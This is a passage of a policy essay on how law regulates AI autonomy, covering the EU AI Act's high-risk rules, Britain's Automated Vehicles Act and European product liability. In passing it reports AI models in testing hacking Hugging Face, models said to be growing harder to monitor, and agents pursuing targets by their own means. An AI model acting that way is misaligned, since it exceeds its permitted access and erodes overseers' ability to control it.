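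The law can make imprecise measurement less of a problem for a capability threshold by deciding who bears the uncertainty. It could treat a model as above the threshold unless good tests show that it is below. Developers of some harmless models would then have unnecessary duties, and that burden could be considerable. But developers would have a reason to pay for convincing tests, because a lenient test would no longer exempt them from those duties.

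## Rules based on risk and on liability for harm

A capability threshold imposes the same duties on a model whether a hospital uses it to set drug doses or a toy company uses it to write riddles. Other laws start from what a system is for, how safely it performs, or what harm it has done. These laws give developers better targets than merely having a human present, though most of them still consider autonomy.

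### The EU's risk classes

The EU's AI Act mentions "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of an AI system, but a developer's duties depend mainly on the system's purpose. The Act bans a few practices outright, and since 2 December 2026 these have included generating realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. High-risk uses are legal but carry heavy duties. Some other systems, such as chatbots, only have to meet transparency rules, and most systems carry no special duties.

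A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that other EU law requires an outside body to assess before sale. This includes most medical software that guides treatment. A system is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it.

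Adding a human does not change a system's class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement changes neither a system's purpose nor its area of use, so a developer can't escape the duties "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". For example, software that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk even if bank staff must click "approve" on every loan. The dosing firm would be in the same position, because its software is a medical device in all three designs.

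The classes reward developers for choosing a less dangerous purpose, or for describing the purpose differently. Under the July 2026 amendments to the Act, software does not perform a safety function if its maker intends it solely for convenience, automation or better performance. But the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people, so a lift manufacturer could not avoid it by presenting door-control software as a convenience feature if a failure could cause the doors to crush someone.

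### Human oversight as a duty

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The oversight must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. Autonomy therefore helps determine how much oversight a system needs, which is a better use for it than deciding whether the system needs any safeguards.

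A firm can still try to satisfy this duty with a nominal supervisor. Suppose compliance costs the dosing firm $5 million whichever design it builds, as the audit did under the capability threshold. Suppose also that regulators decide Article 14 rules out design C because nobody oversees it. If inspectors accepted any pharmacist as oversight, the firm would build B, which would earn $2 million more than A and injure the most patients. Inspectors could use the word "effectively" to reject B, but they would need evidence of how many errors the pharmacist catches.

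Liability could make up for weak inspection here. With C unavailable, a charge of only $0.1 million per injury would make A more profitable than B.

### The exemptions for minor tasks

The Act exempts some systems on the list of uses if they have little influence on decisions. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions in Article 6(3), which the draft guidelines illustrate with examples:

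| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Providing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting unusual decisions | Comparing officials' completed decisions with past ones | Proposing a new assessment from criteria inferred from past decisions |
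| Preparatory task | Pointing an official to the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

The European Commission says that a system meeting one of these conditions needs no separate assessment of whether it is dangerous, and may be exempt even though some risks remain. Here the law depends on how much the machine contributes to a human decision rather than directly on harm. This is close to an autonomy threshold.

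Developers could therefore benefit again from having a nominal reviewer. For example, software might detect contamination in a city's water supply and recommend which pipes to close, with an engineer approving each closure. Its developer might call the recommendation preparatory because the engineer decides. Under the draft, however, software that makes a specific recommendation about the case does not count as preparatory.

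The exemption for detecting unusual decisions leaves more room. Software may flag an official's completed decision as out of line with earlier ones, and the official may then change it after "proper human review". Under the draft, this review must be meaningful and comprehensive. An official who reversed every flagged decision within seconds would not meet that standard, but the developer classifies the system before selling it, when no official has reviewed anything.

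The Act limits these exemptions by always classifying a listed system that profiles people as high-risk. Profiling means evaluating personal matters such as someone's health, reliability or economic situation, so most software for scoring borrowers or ranking job applicants cannot qualify for them. The draft also treats modules that jointly influence a decision, including AI agents that work together, as one system. If regulators enforce this, it will address the risk Paz warned of, that firms could split a system into harmless-looking parts.

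A developer decides whether its system qualifies for an exemption, but must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can overrule the developer, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the duties. Under Article 6, the Commission must remove a condition for exemption if reliable evidence shows this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. These checks are useful, but an authority will investigate a plausible description only if it suspects a problem.

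The guidelines are still a draft. The Commission released them for consultation on 19 May 2026 after missing a February deadline, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

### Later dates and an incentive to leave designs alone

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to missing technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. By October 2026 European standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

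Some organizations will also have to assess how a listed system would affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that this duty also applies from 2 December 2027.

Under the new dates, a developer that lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A firm might therefore rush an unfinished system to market in November 2027, then delay a major safety improvement because changing the design would make all the requirements apply. Legislators had a fair reason to spare existing products the cost of new certification, but they would have served that purpose better by letting old designs keep their exemption after safety improvements.

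Any list of uses is also incomplete. The agent that paid $40,000 to a fraudster would not be high-risk, because paying suppliers is not in any of the eight areas. Software that assesses the credit of companies is not high-risk either, although a company mistakenly refused credit could have to lay off employees. The Commission can add uses to the list, but new uses for AI agents will probably appear faster than it can add them.

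### Britain's self-driving test

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* bases its self-driving test on a vehicle's performance as well as its designers' intentions. A vehicle passes if its designers intended one of its features to let it travel autonomously and if it can do so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

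The government must write safety principles that aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. Matching the average driver might not be enough, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The government cannot authorize any vehicle until Parliament has approved the principles. A vehicle may be safe enough on motorways but not in towns, so each authorization has to specify where and when the vehicle may drive itself.

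Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* reports that the Act followed a four-year review by the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland. The commissions wanted a public authority to decide whether a vehicle was safe enough to drive itself, instead of relying on the manufacturer's design intent. They did not want the law to rest on the SAE levels, which they saw as a vocabulary for engineers rather than a legal test.

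They also disagreed with SAE about what the person inside the car should have to do. Under J3016, a Level 3 driver should notice some obvious failures, such as a burst tyre, even if the car does not ask for help. The commissions thought that someone who is allowed to stop watching should only have to respond to a clear demand to take over. When a car makes such a demand, the Act requires it, as far as reasonably practicable, to give the person enough time to respond, keep driving safely in the meantime, and deal safely with the situation if the person never responds. A car that relied on a sleeping driver waking up would not meet these requirements, whatever its SAE level.

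While an authorized feature is driving, the person in a position to take over is the "user-in-charge". Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this person generally commits no offence for how the vehicle drives. Instead, a company called the authorized self-driving entity must make sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. The company must be competent, of good repute and "of good financial standing", so the government considers its finances before its vehicles carry anyone. The government can suspend an authorization if a vehicle breaks a traffic rule. For journeys with no user-in-charge, it can also require a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems.

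A company that wants authorization is therefore better off making its car drive more safely, and it can't avoid responsibility by blaming the person in the driver's seat. This is a large improvement on a rule that depends only on whether the seat is occupied.

But the Act still has an autonomy threshold. A car that needs constant monitoring does not count as travelling autonomously, so its maker needs no authorization and its driver has no immunity. The Act would not have protected the safety driver in Tempe, because her job was to monitor the car. A company whose software cannot pass the test can still sell it as driver assistance. The car must meet ordinary approval rules, but nobody has to show that the software and a bored driver are together as safe as a careful driver alone.

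The Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself, which reduces the benefit of keeping a car below the threshold for self-driving. A company that sold a supervised system under a name like "Full Self-Driving" would risk prosecution. It is too early to know how companies will respond, since the part of the Act that contains the test was not yet in force on 12 June 2026.

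### Product liability in Europe

When the dosing firm had to pay for every injury, it chose careful supervision without anyone having to inspect its pharmacists. The closest equivalent in European law is the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defects in their products.

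The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. If the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. This helps victims when nobody can explain why a model produced a particular output.

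A system's autonomy and the presence of a supervisor make almost no difference to these rules. The directive does not reduce a maker's liability to the victim when someone else also contributed to the damage. If a defect in the dosing software injured a patient, the firm would have to pay in full even if a hurried pharmacist had missed the error. It might then recover part of the money from the pharmacist's employer. The directive therefore gives defendants who can blame another person much less protection than California's AB 316 leaves them.

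However, the directive covers less than a charge on all harm would, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data. An applicant who is denied a loan because of biased software gets no compensation under it, and neither does the small company that lost $40,000.

A maker can also escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. The defence still rewards unpredictability, but only slightly, because it depends on what the most advanced knowledge could have revealed, regardless of what the maker tried to find out.

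### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did.

Its preamble left out cases in which an AI only gave advice and a person then made the decision. The drafters reasoned that a victim could trace such harm to the person in the ordinary way. This would have put an autonomy threshold inside a liability law. If an employee had followed the software without thinking and clicked "approve", the company could still have argued that the employee had made the decision, and so denied victims the new help.

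The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement. Accidents involving AI agents have since revived the debate. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Uuk says several members of the European Parliament have pointed to gaps in the law that leave people and businesses exposed when AI companies' experiments go wrong. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

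The critics are right about the gap in compensation. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were still in testing, but the Product Liability Directive covers products that a maker has put on the market or into service. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive anyway, because it is a company. The AI Act may help prevent such incidents, but it doesn't give victims a right to damages. They would have to rely on national law and usually prove fault.

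### When the driver was supposed to be watching

Makers of supervised systems can argue in their defence that the supervisor should have prevented the harm. Koopman argues that blaming an inattentive driver does not settle whether the car was badly designed. Investigators should also establish whether the car detected the driver's inattention and responded to it.

Koopman distinguishes clear limitations from failures that an ordinary person can't handle. Never stopping for traffic lights is a clear limitation, because a driver can easily learn it. He would treat it as a design defect if a system swerves or brakes faster than an ordinary driver can correct, or has limits that such a driver could not reasonably manage.

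A legislature could apply this reasoning by requiring courts to presume that a car was defective if a driver's ordinary lapse of attention led to a crash while the automation was driving. The maker would then have to prove otherwise. A Level 2 label would no longer protect the maker, because drivers' attention wanders at Level 2 even when the manual tells them to stay alert.

The share of harm that a carmaker must pay for could greatly affect its designs. As an invented example, suppose better driver monitoring would cost a carmaker $40 million a year and prevent $100 million of harm from crashes. If juries put a third of the loss on the carmaker, as one did in the Key Largo case, the monitoring would save it about $33 million, which is less than the monitoring costs. If the carmaker had to pay for all of the harm, it would save $100 million and would buy the monitoring.

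The presumption would need limits. Koopman notes that some people seem to buy advanced driver assistance to get them home when they are drunk. He would require cars to detect impairment, but it would be unfair to hold a maker fully responsible for someone who went to great lengths to defeat a good monitoring system. Courts would also have to decide what counts as ordinary. Reaching for a dropped phone probably does, but pressing the accelerator at the same time, as McGee did in Key Largo, is less clear.

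### What liability cannot do

Liability works best for injuries that are common enough to measure and small enough for a company to pay for. Even traffic deaths are rare by this standard. If human drivers cause one death every 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that it was safer.

The risk of a catastrophe is much harder to judge from experience. A system with a 5% chance of causing one each year would still have a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one, so its developer could cite a clean record as evidence of safety and be badly wrong. Full compensation might also be impossible after a catastrophe. A company worth $1 billion that caused $50 billion of damage could pay for at most 2% of it, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem on a much larger scale, and insurers are unlikely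 to cover the rest. The law therefore needs to require tests, safeguards or permission before this kind of harm occurs.

Even before an accident, regulators rely heavily on what companies tell them. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also summarizes an open letter whose signatories warn that the Act's most demanding duties for powerful models depend on the companies' own declarations, and who want the EU to be able to verify those declarations. Rules based on risk will not work much better than autonomy thresholds if the developer supplies the only estimate of the risk.

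Strict liability can also discourage useful products. Suppose a hospital's staff make dosing errors that injure 60 patients a year, and new software would reduce this to 10. The developer might have to compensate those 10 patients but would receive no payment for preventing the other 50 injuries. If the hospital has to pay for its staff's mistakes, the software will save it money, so it should be willing to pay the developer more. But if most victims of human error are never compensated, the hospital saves little, and the safer product may never reach the market. Strict liability for AI is therefore less likely to deter good products where people and organizations also have to pay for the harm they cause without AI.

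Liability rules also have to settle which company should pay. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, argue against placing the whole burden on one company in the supply chain. A model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while a hospital or bank knows how it will use the model but may never learn of the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible and give the other companies duties based on what each one knew and controlled. It is simpler for victims to claim from one company, but that company can recover the money from the others only if its contracts allow it, and a small firm may have little power to negotiate with a large AI developer.

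### Leaving it to existing regulators

A more sceptical view is that existing rules for each industry are enough and autonomous systems need no special framework. Medicines regulators understand doses and bank supervisors understand lending. A hospital must give patients the right dose whether a nurse, a pharmacist or a program calculated it, so a firm gains nothing by changing the human's role. On this view, a general AI law adds a second set of forms and disputes about which rule takes priority.

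The EU partly accepted this argument in July 2026. The amending regulation moved machinery out of the main part of the AI Act and into the EU's existing machinery law. It also told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where the rules for a particular industry protect people well enough that some of the Act's duties need not apply. But the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Legislators evidently thought that machinery regulators should oversee AI in machines but needed new rules to do so.

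Those old rules can fail when no responsible person is in control. Reed and colleagues quote the Mills Review, a 2026 report for Britain's financial regulator, which warns that the regulator may be unable to identify "a de facto responsible party" when AI makes a decision. A bank manager can fairly answer for a lending policy she wrote, but it is harder to say what she should have done about an agent that found its own way to meet her targets. The usual, sensible answer is that she should not have deployed an agent she could not control, but a regulator then needs a way to judge in advance whether she can control it.

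Industry rules are also less suited to an agent that works across several industries. An agent might compare loans, sign a contract for a van and pay the deposit. Each step may fall under a different regulator, which may see only that step. All of the rules still apply, so the van's buyer may have good legal claims. But the buyer will have difficulty showing which company controlled the step that went wrong, and may need a log that only the agent's developer holds.
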